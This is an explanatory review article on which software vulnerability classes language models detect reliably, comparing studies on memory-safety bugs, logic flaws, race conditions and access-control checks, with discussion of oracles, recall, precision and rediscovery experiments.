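# Which Vulnerability Classes Language Models Find Reliably and Which They Still Miss

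## Vulnerability classes and what it means to find one

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program or its design that lets someone make the program do what its owners meant to forbid, such as revealing data or accepting a forged order. For decades people have looked for these mistakes by reading code and running automated tools over it. Since about 2024 they have also used large language models, usually as agents, which can read files, run programs and choose their own next step. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, review the published evidence and conclude that by October 2025 agents could discover, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human help. In 2026 the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled.

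Totals like that combine very different kinds of mistakes. A vulnerability class is a group of security flaws with the same kind of cause, and a model that finds nearly every flaw in one class may find few in another. Five classes range from easy to hard to check: memory-safety bugs, logic flaws, race conditions, side channels and protocol design errors.

Most studies label flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public list maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition in software, firmware, hardware or a service that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. CWE-798, for example, covers passwords or keys that a developer has written directly into the code. Version 5.0, which MITRE announced in *News & Events* in October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses. The list is far finer than five classes, so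 comparing studies mostly means grouping their CWE numbers sensibly.

### One service, five flaws

Suppose a small service moves money between accounts. A customer's app sends the server an account number, a payee, an amount and a short note, and the server checks the request and updates a database.

The server, written in C, copies the note into a block of 24 bytes without checking its length. A longer note runs past the end of the block and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it. MITRE classifies this classic buffer overflow as *CWE-120*. It is a memory-safety bug, a flaw that lets a program read or write memory it should not. It is spatial because the write lands out of bounds, whereas a temporal bug touches memory that the program has already freed.

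Confirming a buffer overflow doesn't require knowing what the program is for. A sanitizer is a tool that stops a running program when it makes an illegal memory access, so it can serve as an oracle, a check that decides automatically whether a suspected bug is real. Fuzzers rely on the same signal. They run the program on large numbers of generated inputs and watch for failures, including many memory errors that would be silent without a sanitizer. Neither tool can show that a program is free of bugs, because an input has to reach the faulty line before either can detect the error.

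Now suppose the server checks that the caller has logged in, but not that the caller owns the account it debits. Any customer can then spend another customer's money. MITRE's *CWE-639* covers this case and groups it with business logic errors and authorization errors. It is a logic flaw, meaning that the code runs without crashing but breaks a rule the program is meant to keep. A rule that must always hold in a correct program is called an invariant. Often nobody has written the invariant down, and experiments with known logic bugs have found that this is a bottleneck for models.

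A test can check for a flaw automatically once somebody states the rule, here that no transfer may debit an account whose owner did not order it. The test can log in as one customer, order a transfer from another's account and fail if that account's balance changes. Database researchers have worked this way for years, because a database can return wrong rows without raising an error. One of their rules, ternary logic partitioning, splits a query into three, covering the rows for which a condition is true, false or unknown. The combined results must equal the result of the original query; otherwise the database has a bug. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) describes designing such rules by hand as a bottleneck and presents Argus, a system that uses a language model to discover them.

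The server also reads the balance, checks that it covers the transfer and writes the new balance, with no lock to stop a second transfer from running between these steps. MITRE's *CWE-362* gives nearly the same example. An account holds 100. A transfer of 80 reads that balance and computes 20, but stalls before writing it. A transfer of 1 also reads 100 and computes 99. The first transfer then writes 20 and the second writes 99. The customer has sent 81 but still has 99, instead of the 19 that would remain if the transfers had run one after the other.

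A race condition is a flaw that appears only when concurrent operations happen in a particular order, so a test to confirm one has to produce that order. The test also needs a way to detect the damage, such as a rule about what an account's final balance should be. MITRE suggests stress tests with many simultaneous calls, or artificial delays that widen the timing window, and warns that tests from outside the program will not detect races with very narrow windows.

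Some races are easier to confirm because they end in a memory error. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), an account of agent-assisted bug hunting at Arizona State University, reports one in the Linux kernel's networking code. A list of devices could change while another thread was still working through it, and the kernel then used memory it had already freed, which a sanitizer can detect. The bug still survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing and repeated code review, from January 2022 to March 2026. Fuzzers prioritize inputs that reach new code, so a rare ordering of code they have already reached gives them no signal until it causes a crash. One study could classify this bug as a race condition and another as a temporal memory error, and their results per class would differ for that reason alone.

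For large transfers, the service requires a secret code. The server compares the customer's entry with the stored code byte by byte and stops at the first wrong byte. Its answer is always correct, but it takes slightly longer to reject an entry with more correct bytes at the start, which reveals part of the secret. This is a side channel, a leak of secret data through something measurable about the program, such as its running time, rather than its output. MITRE's *CWE-208* lists real products with this flaw, including a router's password check. The oracle here is a test that times the comparison over many runs, using entries that match the secret to different degrees, and checks whether the timing differences exceed the noise. Cryptographers avoid the flaw with constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on the secret.

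The last flaw is in the message protocol. Each transfer order carries the customer's signature but no freshness value, such as a sequence number or time stamp. The server checks signatures correctly, but a recorded order will pass the same check if someone sends it again. MITRE's *CWE-294* traces this capture-replay flaw to the design phase and recommends adding a sequence number or time stamp and protecting it cryptographically against alteration.

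A protocol design error is a flaw in the rules by which systems interact. Code that follows those rules exactly still has the flaw, so comparing the code with its specification doesn't reveal it. An automatic check needs a formal model of the protocol that describes the messages, what an eavesdropper can do, and the property that should hold, which here is that the server carries out each order at most once. Somebody has to write this model and think of the property before a checking program can search for a sequence of events that violates it.

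### How oracles shape the evidence

The oracle matters while the model is still searching. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's agents look for flaws. The model reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats this until it files a report or stops. When the suspected flaw is a memory bug, a sanitizer eliminates wrong guesses before any person sees them. Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real. Carlini and colleagues write that they lose this near-perfect means of validation when they look for logic bugs.

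Bajaj and colleagues' agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a demonstration that the agents had run against a local copy of the site. A further automatic pass, which kept only flaws under a remote attacker's control, halved the number of reports. Manual review still found many false positives. In one of them, an agent reported that an outside application's access would let one user see another user's data, but that application's business rules entitled both users to the same data. Running the software could not have corrected this mistake, because the agent was wrong about the rule.

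There is evidence that models can find logic flaws. Bajaj and colleagues consider agents well suited to them because an agent can form hypotheses about a particular application and write a custom check for each. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic restricted to selected partners, found complete authentication bypasses in web applications. A short list of confirmed logic flaws could therefore mean that the models missed the rest or that they reported flaws that were hard to confirm.

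Letting models write the missing oracles helps only if the oracles are good. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, found that 38 mention generated checks too loose to catch the faults they should, while 11 mention checks so strict that they reject correct behaviour. The review cautions that how often studies report a failure may not match how often it occurs. Loose checks are harder to notice because they leave no trace of the flaws they miss, whereas strict ones produce false alarms that someone will eventually look at.

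Researchers scoring a model face the same constraint as the model. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) compares twelve testing systems that adapt to feedback and finds only two with an oracle specific to security. The others rely on general signals such as crashes, code coverage and successful compilation. Authentication bypasses, business logic flaws and side channels may not trigger any of these. One of Anthropic's benchmarks runs models on roughly a thousand open-source repositories and grades the worst crash they can produce, so finding missing ownership checks would not raise a model's score.

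Ease of verification also affects which findings get published. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons why the bugs in their post are mostly memory-safety bugs: these bugs are easy to verify, critical software is largely written in C and C++, the bugs left in heavily audited code are hard to find and so make a good test, and their team knows memory corruption well. These reasons are sensible, but they make the share of memory bugs among published findings a poor guide to their share among the flaws models can find.

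### Four tasks under one name

Papers use "vulnerability detection" for at least four different tasks, and a good score on one of them says little about the others.

Labelling is the simplest task to set up. The model receives a single function, such as the one that debits an account, and answers whether it is vulnerable. A model can answer correctly without understanding the flaw. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) is named for cases in which a model reaches the right verdict but invents the justification. A model can also score well by flagging most functions, whether or not they are vulnerable. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a system of several cooperating models on pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. The system flagged 82.7% of the vulnerable functions, but only 48.8% of its alarms were correct. With equal numbers of vulnerable and patched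 functions, flagging every function would make 50% of the alarms correct.

To locate a flaw, the model has to say where it is, often in a whole file or repository. Papers differ in what they count as a hit. *LLMSec-AV* (2026), on software for autonomous vehicles, accepts any report within 10 lines of the true location. Under this rule, a tool that produces many warnings will hit some flaws by chance, so the paper also scores each tool with its warnings placed at random over the same stretches of code. Only the improvement over that baseline counts as locating.

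To reproduce a vulnerability, a model starts from a flaw that someone has already described and produces an input that triggers it. For the transfer service, the model would be told that the balance check and the debit don't share a lock, and would then write a test that produces a wrong balance. This takes skill, but someone else has already done the hard step of suspecting the race. Lbath and colleagues treat reproduction as part of validation, which also includes rejecting false candidates.

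Discovering a vulnerability means reporting a previously unknown flaw in real software, with no candidate to start from. Carlini and colleagues turned to this task partly because a model may succeed on known vulnerabilities by remembering what it read about them during training. A previously unknown bug cannot have been in the training data.

### Recall, precision and unknown misses

Two numbers describe how well a search went. Recall is the share of the bugs present that a method finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real bugs:

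recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of real bugs the method reported, FN (false negatives) is the number of real bugs it missed, and FP (false positives) is the number of its reports that were wrong.

Suppose a larger version of the transfer service contains 20 flaws, ten of them memory-safety bugs and ten from the other classes. A model files 16 reports, of which 12 are correct. Its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision is 12/16, or 75%. If ten of the reports concern memory safety and are all correct, then only two of the other six are correct. Recall is then 100% for memory-safety bugs and 20% for the other classes, while precision is 100% for memory-safety bugs and 33% for the other classes, differences that the overall figures don't show.

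High precision does not show that a model has high recall. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) varied the number of flaws in each test file. In C files, Qwen2.5-32B, an open model now well behind the best, made no false reports, but its recall fell from 70% with one flaw per file to 15% with nine. A test's design can also make precision uninformative. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tests models only on vulnerable functions, so no report can be false and precision is always 100%, as the paper notes.

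In a scanning campaign on real software, people can measure precision by checking each report, but they can't measure recall because nobody knows how many bugs the model missed. A campaign with a thousand confirmed bugs may have found most of the bugs in the software or only a small fraction. For this reason, Lbath and colleagues chose precision as their measure of correctness. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) computes both precision and recall on a set of known vulnerabilities, but for ordinary open-source projects it gives only the number of reports, the number of files they involve and the false positives in a sample.

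Test sets with known bugs let researchers measure what share of those bugs a model finds, but they make precision harder to judge because a report that matches no known bug may still be correct. For this reason, *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) does not automatically count unmatched reports as false, and its manual inspection found that many of them described real defects.

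Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built such a set at Airbnb from flaws the company had confirmed and fixed. Each flaw had to be present just before its fix and absent just after. One model reviewed the code without knowing what was wrong with it, and a second judged whether the first model's findings would have dealt with the known flaw. The result measures recall on bugs that bounty hunters, outside testers or staff had already caught. If all of them tended to overlook the same kind of flaw, it would be largely missing from the test.

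From here on, a model finds a class reliably if its recall on that class is high and stays high across repeated runs, other models and other code bases. This is stricter than common usage. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview can "reliably identify" a wide range of vulnerabilities, including logic bugs, and support this with examples of what it found. Examples show that a model can find a class, but not how often it fails to. The same team found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system through a search of about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

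The Airbnb tests show why testing one model on one task is not enough either. When the agents reviewed the code change that had introduced each flaw, GPT-5.5 did best, finding 57% of 40 flaws after a round of prompt tuning. When they searched the whole repository, Sonnet 4.6 did best, finding 69% of 49 flaws. With so few flaws, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 42% to 72% for GPT-5.5 and from 56% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6. All the flaws came from one company's code, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri have not yet tested whether the results hold elsewhere.

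## Detection tests on labelled code

Tests on labelled code start from flaws that people have already found and fixed. Most researchers collect them from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), which numbers individual flaws in particular products. A CVE record often links to the code change that fixed the flaw. Researchers label the changed function vulnerable as it stood before the fix and safe as it stood afterwards. The record usually also gives a CWE number, which identifies the type of flaw. A model judges one version at a time, and researchers group its verdicts by CWE number to score each class.

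The vulnerable and fixed versions of a function may differ by a single line. Pair-correctness is the share of pairs in which a model flags the vulnerable version and passes the fixed one, as it should if it recognizes the flaw. A model that flags every function or none scores 0%, and tossing a coin for each function would score 25% on average.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, measured how much easier a test becomes when the safe functions are unrelated to the vulnerable ones. They fine-tuned (further trained) five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on labelled C and C++ functions. After training on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 24% of the unrelated safe functions in its test but 94% of patched ones. It had apparently learned what sort of code tends to contain flaws, which patched code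 still resembles. Training on written explanations as well as labels cut the share of patched functions wrongly flagged to 65%, but the model then missed more real flaws.

Larger models have similar trouble. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested eight general models on 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul, a widely used C and C++ dataset. With a neutrally worded request, GPT 5.2 flagged at least 90% of the vulnerable functions, but also 86% of the patched ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73% of the vulnerable functions and 63% of the patched ones. The test limited explanations to ten words, which may have lowered the models' accuracy.

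### Data flow and missing protections

In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) report the clearest contrast between classes. They collected 100 pairs from Python projects, with CVEs from 2021 to 2025 and 48 CWE numbers. The DREA system has two agents. A stronger model forms a hypothesis about the function and decides what evidence it needs, and a small local model searches the repository for that evidence. Sun and Meng tested three models in the stronger role and compared each with the same model reading only the function.

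When the models read only the function, they did about as well as random guessing. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 19% of pairs right, GPT-5.2 21% and GLM-4.7 26%. With the repository search, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 42% right, GPT-5.2 30% and GLM-4.7 34%.

Even with these gains, accuracy varied widely between classes. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 69.2% of pairs right for cross-site scripting (CWE-79), where user text reaches a web page without being made harmless, and 71.4% for code injection (CWE-94), where a program runs user text as code. For CWE-502, where a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, the three models scored between 42.9% and 57.1%. They scored 0–20% for improper access control (CWE-284) and 14.3–28.6% for improper input validation (CWE-20).

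For flaws like cross-site scripting, the code contains both the place where outside data enters and the place where it does harm, so a model can trace the data between them and look for a safeguard. When the flaw is a missing protection, there is no such path to trace. In the transfer service, the code that debits the account looks normal, and a reader will notice the missing ownership check only if they know one belongs there.

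One of the Python flaws closely resembles that missing check. A function for publishing draft records checked whether the user could publish in general, but not whether they could publish that particular draft. The function looks protected when read alone, but DREA found the flaw by comparing it with neighbouring functions for reading, editing and deleting drafts, which all checked the particular draft. An unwritten invariant may therefore be recoverable from other code that follows it.

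Access to that other code was not enough in most cases, since the 0–20% for access control already includes the repository search. DeepSeek-V3.2 used 37% more text on average when it missed a flaw than when it found one. Sun and Meng conclude that the models are limited by their reasoning rather than their access to information. They also noticed that models that gave a wrong explanation often blamed "insufficient input validation", whatever the real flaw was. This habit may not help even with CWE-20, the class for improper input validation, because a model that suspects poor validation everywhere will tend to flag the patched version as well and so get the pair wrong.

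These per-class figures come from very few pairs. There are 13 for cross-site scripting and seven each for CWE-20, CWE-94 and CWE-502, and the top score of 20% on access control is one pair out of five. The 95% confidence interval for one success in five runs from under 1% to 72%, and for nine in 13 it runs from 39% to 91%. All three models were tested on the same pairs, so their agreement adds little evidence.

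Better support comes from a test in other languages with mostly different models. In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 1,970 C and C++ functions, in pairs, and gave the models the surrounding code, including functions up to two calls away. To get credit, a model had to name the actual flaw, and a second model checked its answer against the CVE description. Li and colleagues compared general models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, with VULPO-4B, a small model they had trained with rewards for giving the right verdict, pointing to the right code and identifying the right cause.

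Every model did poorly on CWE-284, including VULPO-4B, whose training rewarded correct explanations and put it well ahead of the general models on use-after-free, double free and race conditions. That training apparently helps when the clues are scattered through the code, but it did not teach the model to notice a missing authorization check. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to having to infer security rules that the code does not state.

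Models' poor detection of access-control flaws is therefore the best-supported result for any vulnerability class in these tests, though neither study shows how large the shortfall is. Newer test sets may not settle this soon. *CWE-bench* (2026), for example, has tasks for half of the injection weaknesses in its scope but only 16% of the access-control weaknesses.

### Verdicts, reasons and wording

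Sun and Meng also measured how often models reached a correct verdict for the wrong reason. They had GPT-4.1 compare each correct "vulnerable" verdict with the CVE description and the fix. Depending on the model and method, 26% to 55% of these verdicts came with a wrong explanation. DeepSeek-V3.2 with repository search flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions but explained only 36 correctly. Two security researchers checked 50 of GPT-4.1's decisions and agreed with 96% and 94% of them.

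Li and colleagues found a wider gap in 6,560 answers from DeepSeek-R1. The model correctly called the code vulnerable in 5,527 of them, a recall of 84%. About two-thirds of those 5,527 answers named the wrong CWE, although some of these still described the right cause. If only answers with the right cause count, recall falls to 29%, or about 1,900 answers.

Models can also judge the same code differently when the wording of the prompt changes. Shahriar and colleagues kept each function fixed and varied the prompt's information about the code's author, what to look for, the stakes, or the result of an earlier check. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 17 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions when asked to look for violations of secure-coding rules than when asked to verify compliance, but its false-alarm rate also rose by 23 points. Across all models and wordings, false-alarm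 rates and recall moved together almost one for one, and precision stayed near 50%. The wording changed how readily models reported a flaw but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

The size of the effect varied by class. Shahriar and colleagues divided the 14 most common CWEs in their test into those recognizable from a pattern in the code and those that require reasoning about the program's state. Changing the author shifted recall by an average of 17.0 points for the reasoning group and 8.6 for the pattern group. Changing what the model had to look for shifted it by 23.2 points for the reasoning group and 18.0 for the pattern group. When the wording stressed the benefits of passing safe code or the consequences of missing a flaw, recall shifted almost equally for the two groups, by 25.7 and 24.8 points respectively.

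A large shift suggests that a model was unsure of its verdict, but it does not measure the model's detection rate. Such shifts also mean that two studies can rank classes differently just because they worded the task differently. Under the neutral wording, four of the models averaged a recall of 90.8% on the pattern group and 79.2% on the reasoning group. Most models in this test also flagged most of the patched functions, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

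### Why memory safety looks both easy and hard

The results on memory safety seem contradictory. In Li and colleagues' test, all the models did relatively well on unchecked buffer copies (CWE-120) and integer overflow (CWE-190), where a number becomes too large for its storage and wraps around. The general models did much worse than VULPO-4B on use-after-free (CWE-416), race conditions (CWE-362) and double free (CWE-415), where a program frees the same memory twice.

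Huang and colleagues also found that their fine-tuned models had trouble with memory lifetimes. They used a language model to sort the models' errors into eight categories. In one setting, with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, 37.0% of the missed flaws involved a misapplied vulnerability category, such as treating a security flaw as an ordinary robustness problem. Another 24.6% involved concurrency and object lifetimes, a category that combines races with use-after-free, so it is unclear which of the two caused more misses. These percentages are shares of all misses, not miss rates, so a class could account for a quarter of them simply because it is common in the test.

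Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored above 80% on SQL injection and code injection in *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026), which tests models as code reviewers. On use-after-free, they scored only 30% and 20%, respectively. The score reflects whether the model's reasoning flagged the flaw. Some models described the invalid memory access without connecting it to security, so the low scores may be partly due to how models explained the flaw.

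One partial explanation for these conflicting results may be that spatial bugs are easy to find and temporal bugs are hard. A spatial bug is often visible in a single line that copies data without checking its length. A temporal bug involves at least two events, the release of the memory and its later use, which may be in different functions. If this difference fully explained the results, models would detect every spatial bug well and every temporal bug poorly.

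The table compares this with three sets of results. The third column gives Li and colleagues' findings. The fourth and fifth give the average change in recall, in percentage points, when Shahriar and colleagues changed the described author and what the model had to look for. The last column gives results from *SEVRA-BENCH*.

| Weakness | Kind | Recall of general models | Shift with author | Shift with task | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as reviewers |
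|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked buffer copy (CWE-120) | spatial | relatively high | – | – | – |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | spatial | – | 8.6 | 11.8 | – |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | spatial | – | 12.1 | 11.9 | Opus 4.7 below 50% |
| Use-after-free (CWE-416) | temporal | well behind VULPO-4B | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30% and 20% |
| Double free (CWE-415) | temporal | well behind VULPO-4B | 5.0 | 16.0 | – |
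| Race condition (CWE-362) | neither by itself | well behind VULPO-4B | 6.3 | 27.5 | – |

Use-after-free fits the hypothesis everywhere, and unchecked copies and out-of-bounds writes fit too. Out-of-bounds reads do not, since they are spatial but every reviewer in *SEVRA-BENCH* except GPT-5.5 scored below 50% on them. Double free does not fit either. It is temporal, but verdicts on it shifted less than those on any other class when the author changed, and Shahriar and colleagues place it among the flaws a reader can recognize from a pattern.

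They also place races in that group, whereas Li and colleagues count both races and double free among the flaws that need the most reasoning. Races were the only class on which the two people who sorted the CWEs for Shahriar and colleagues initially disagreed. The table supports their hesitation, since the shift for races was among the smallest when the author changed and among the largest when the task changed.

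The spatial–temporal distinction therefore explains only part of the conflict. The distance between the pieces of evidence for a flaw may explain it better. Shahriar and colleagues have in mind an obvious double free within one function, while Li and colleagues describe pointers whose lifetimes extend across several functions. Both kinds of flaw carry the same CWE number. This explanation remains a hypothesis because none of these studies scores flaws by the distance between their parts, but it would account for the exceptions to the spatial–temporal distinction.

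Some of the disagreement also comes from comparing different tasks. In scanning campaigns a sanitizer can confirm a memory bug, whereas in a test on labelled code the model usually has to decide by reading alone. Tests also differ in which vulnerability classes they can compare. Sun and Meng's Python test can't be used to rank memory bugs against injection flaws, because typical Python code doesn't manage memory by hand.

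### Several flaws in one file

Function-level tests check for one flaw at a time, but a reviewer needs to find them all. *Beyond Single Bugs* measures this with exact-file accuracy, the share of files for which a model lists exactly the right set of CWEs. For Llama-3.3-70B, the best model overall, the paper's text reports a fall of 30–40% between files with one flaw and files with many. That roughly fits the model's Python results, which drop 31.6 points, from 50.5% to 18.9%. In C the fall is far steeper, from 94.4% with one flaw to 5.1% with nine.

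Some decline is inevitable, because a longer list offers more chances to leave something out. But if Llama-3.3-70B had found each of nine flaws as reliably as it found a single one, it would have listed all nine in about 60% of files. It seems to have stopped after listing the first few, which is a concern for anyone who treats a model's report on a file as complete.

The paper gives no scores by CWE, so we can't tell whether the models left out mainly the harder classes. The flaws are also artificial, since Qwen2.5-32B wrote them into existing files. The Python figures for Mistral-Small, one of the tested models, are identical to its C figures, presumably by mistake. The general pattern appears in C, C++ and JavaScript, but in Python several models found a larger share of the flaws when a file held nine than when it held one, although they still rarely listed them all.

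### Excerpts, labels and leaked answers

Some functions don't contain enough information for anyone to tell whether they are vulnerable. Li and colleagues give the example of a Linux driver that used the result of a helper function without checking whether the helper had failed. Nothing in the driver's function shows that the helper can fail. Qwen3-4B consistently classified the code as safe when given only that function, but identified the missing check when also given the helper's code. Low scores on isolated functions therefore reflect both weak reasoning and missing evidence. Missing evidence is a bigger problem when the suspected flaw is an absent protection, because the protection might exist in another file.

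The format also excludes whole classes, so these tests provide little evidence about side channels and protocol design. Sun and Meng kept only flaws fixed by changing a single function, but a protocol design error may have no faulty function. Shahriar and colleagues' 14 most common CWEs include race conditions but not timing leaks or replayable messages.

The labels can be wrong. A fix often changes several functions, not all of which were vulnerable. Huang and colleagues combined three standard datasets, PrimeVul, DiverseVul and CVEFixes, and cite earlier work that found the labels in each to be more than 50% accurate, which is a low standard for judging answers. When labels conflicted, they used PrimeVul's because it had the best record. CWE numbers are another source of error because different databases may assign the same CVE to different weaknesses. For this reason, Li and colleagues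 consider exact matching on CWE numbers unreliable and judged answers against the description of the flaw instead.

A "safe" label means only that the known flaw has been fixed, so if a model reports a second, real flaw in a patched function, Sun and Meng's scoring counts it as a false alarm. One remedy is to check labels by running code, as *VulValidate* (2026) does.

Leakage can inflate scores, because CVE descriptions and fixes are public and may be in the training data. Li and colleagues tested for this with 31 pairs fixed after every model's training cutoff, and the models' relative performance stayed much the same. Memorization therefore probably doesn't explain VULPO-4B's lead, but 31 pairs are too few to repeat the comparison for each vulnerability class.

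Leakage can also arise inside an experiment. In Huang and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-8B found 85% of the vulnerable functions when the safe half of the test was unrelated code, and 97% when it was patched code, although both datasets draw on the same pool of vulnerable functions. This may be because the datasets are split differently, so that some functions in the second test were in the model's training data. If so, the 94% false-alarm rate on patched code would be partly due to patched functions that were nearly identical to ones the model had seen labelled "vulnerable".

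Finally, the tested models are dated. Huang and colleagues used small ones, Li and colleagues' general models come from 2025 or earlier, and even Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 now have stronger successors. Newer models would probably score higher on all these tests, but it is less clear that the differences between classes have shrunk. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, the three strongest reviewers led the others on every CWE, yet Opus 4.7 still scored at least 50 points lower on use-after-free than on injection. Missing rules also remain hard for newer models to detect. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 found on average only 23% of the logic flaws in running applications.

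## Rediscovery experiments with known logic bugs

A model can miss a logic flaw because it doesn't know the rule or doesn't notice that the code breaks it. Rediscovery experiments can distinguish these two failures, which tests on labelled code rarely do. Researchers give a model a version of a program from before a known bug was fixed and ask it to find that bug, telling it the violated rule in some runs but not in others.

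Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes a rediscovery experiment with 21 old logic bugs. The company's Frontier Red Team compared four ways of using a model to look for them and concluded that the simplest methods worked best.

### Twenty-one bugs and four methods

The bugs came from four open-source libraries. Nine were in SQLite, a database engine, and eight in image-png, which reads and writes image files. Three were in zstd and one in Brotli, both of which compress data. According to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), the bugs were disclosed between 2016 and 2026.

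Each of the 21 bugs broke a rule specific to its program, and no general tool detects bugs like these. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes program-specific properties, such as a rule that each voter votes only once, from universal ones, such as memory safety.

Anthropic's team used each bug's fix as the oracle. An input counted as a hit if the patched and unpatched versions produced different output or return values. The model received the unpatched source code but not the patch. In the blind setting it had to infer the invariant from the code, and in the informed setting the researchers supplied the invariant. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, which were scored only after the run ended. Each method had three runs per bug and was credited with finding the bug if any run produced a hit.

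In agentic code review, the model reads the source code and looks for flaws. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to argue step by step that the program follows its rules, and a step that fails points to a possible bug. In assisted fuzzing, the model writes the checks and a fuzzer generates inputs that might violate them.

Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols instead of actual values and uses a solver to find values that lead to a given result. In the transfer service, let *b* be the payer's balance and *a* the amount. The code checks that *a* ≤ *b* and then sets the balance to *b* − *a*. To find a bug here, the solver needs a rule that the code might break, such as that sending money never makes the payer richer. It then looks for values with *a* ≤ *b* and *b* − *a* > *b*, and finds *a* = −1, which shows that the code accepts negative amounts.

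The table gives the number of bugs that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026, rediscovered with each method.

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 found by reading the source, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

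According to Pogorelec, the model spotted the 13 bugs counted for symbolic execution while reviewing the source code, and the engine confirmed only two of them. The count therefore reflects the model more than the method. *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) credits symbolic execution with all 13, which makes it look much closer to code review in effectiveness than it was.

The fuzzing result is also limited in scope, because fuzzing can find logic bugs when it has a good check. In *Finding Bugs*, matklad (2026) describes writing a small fuzzer to look for a known bug that made Rust's regular-expression library return the wrong match for some text. The fuzzer found that bug and a second one in the same version. matklad recommends comparing a program's answers with known correct ones, for instance from a slower but simpler implementation, but calls the case very weak evidence,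 having known beforehand which bug to look for. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's low scores for fuzzing reflect the checks and input generators in Anthropic's experiment as well as the technique.

### How much of the gap the missing rule explains

With code review, Mythos 5 missed ten bugs in the blind setting and only one in the informed setting, so it could find at least nine of those ten once it had the rule. With proofs, it missed 13 bugs in the blind setting and could find all of them once it had the rule.

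The size of the effect is easier to see if a blind search has two steps: arriving at the right rule, then showing that the code breaks it. If the second step is equally hard whether the model inferred the rule or received it, then

blind recall = *q* × informed recall

where *q* is the share of bugs for which the model arrives at the right rule unaided. For code review, 11/21 = *q* × 20/21, so *q* is 11/20, or 55%. For proofs it is 8/21, or 38%. By this estimate, Mythos 5 almost always saw that a rule was broken if it had the rule, but arrived at the rule only about half the time.

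Twenty-one bugs are enough to show that the gap is real. If the rule made no difference, a bug found in only one setting would be equally likely to turn up in either. If the one bug missed in the informed setting was also missed in the blind setting, nine bugs were found only in the informed setting and none only in the blind one. The probability of a split at least that uneven is 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.4%. If that bug was found in the blind setting, the split is ten to one and the probability is about 1.2%.

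The sample is too small to say much more than that. The 95% confidence interval for 11 hits out of 21 is 30% to 74%, and the difference between 11 for code review and 8 for proofs could easily be due to chance. These calculations also treat the bugs as independent, although 17 of the 21 come from two projects. A model that understands SQLite well could do well on all nine SQLite bugs.

The total of 11 also doesn't show that the model finds such bugs reliably, because a bug counted as found if at least one of three runs succeeded. The average recall of a single blind run could be anywhere from 17% to 52%.

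A larger problem for the two-step reading is that a stated rule also shows where to look. Suppose someone tells the model that a decoder must reject images whose header gives an impossible width. This also indicates which part of the code matters and that something there is probably wrong. Without being told, the model might have listed the same rule among hundreds of others and not checked it.

Antipov reports that, across all models and methods, the team found 316 other bugs in the old versions of these projects, about 15 for each bug in the benchmark. Developers already knew of or had fixed 189 of them, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127. A blind run that pursued one of these 316 bugs instead and proved it real would still have scored as a miss. So *q* is better understood as the chance that a model singles out the right rule than as the chance that it knows the rule. An experiment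 could separate the two by giving a model the location without the rule, or a long list of rules with only one broken.

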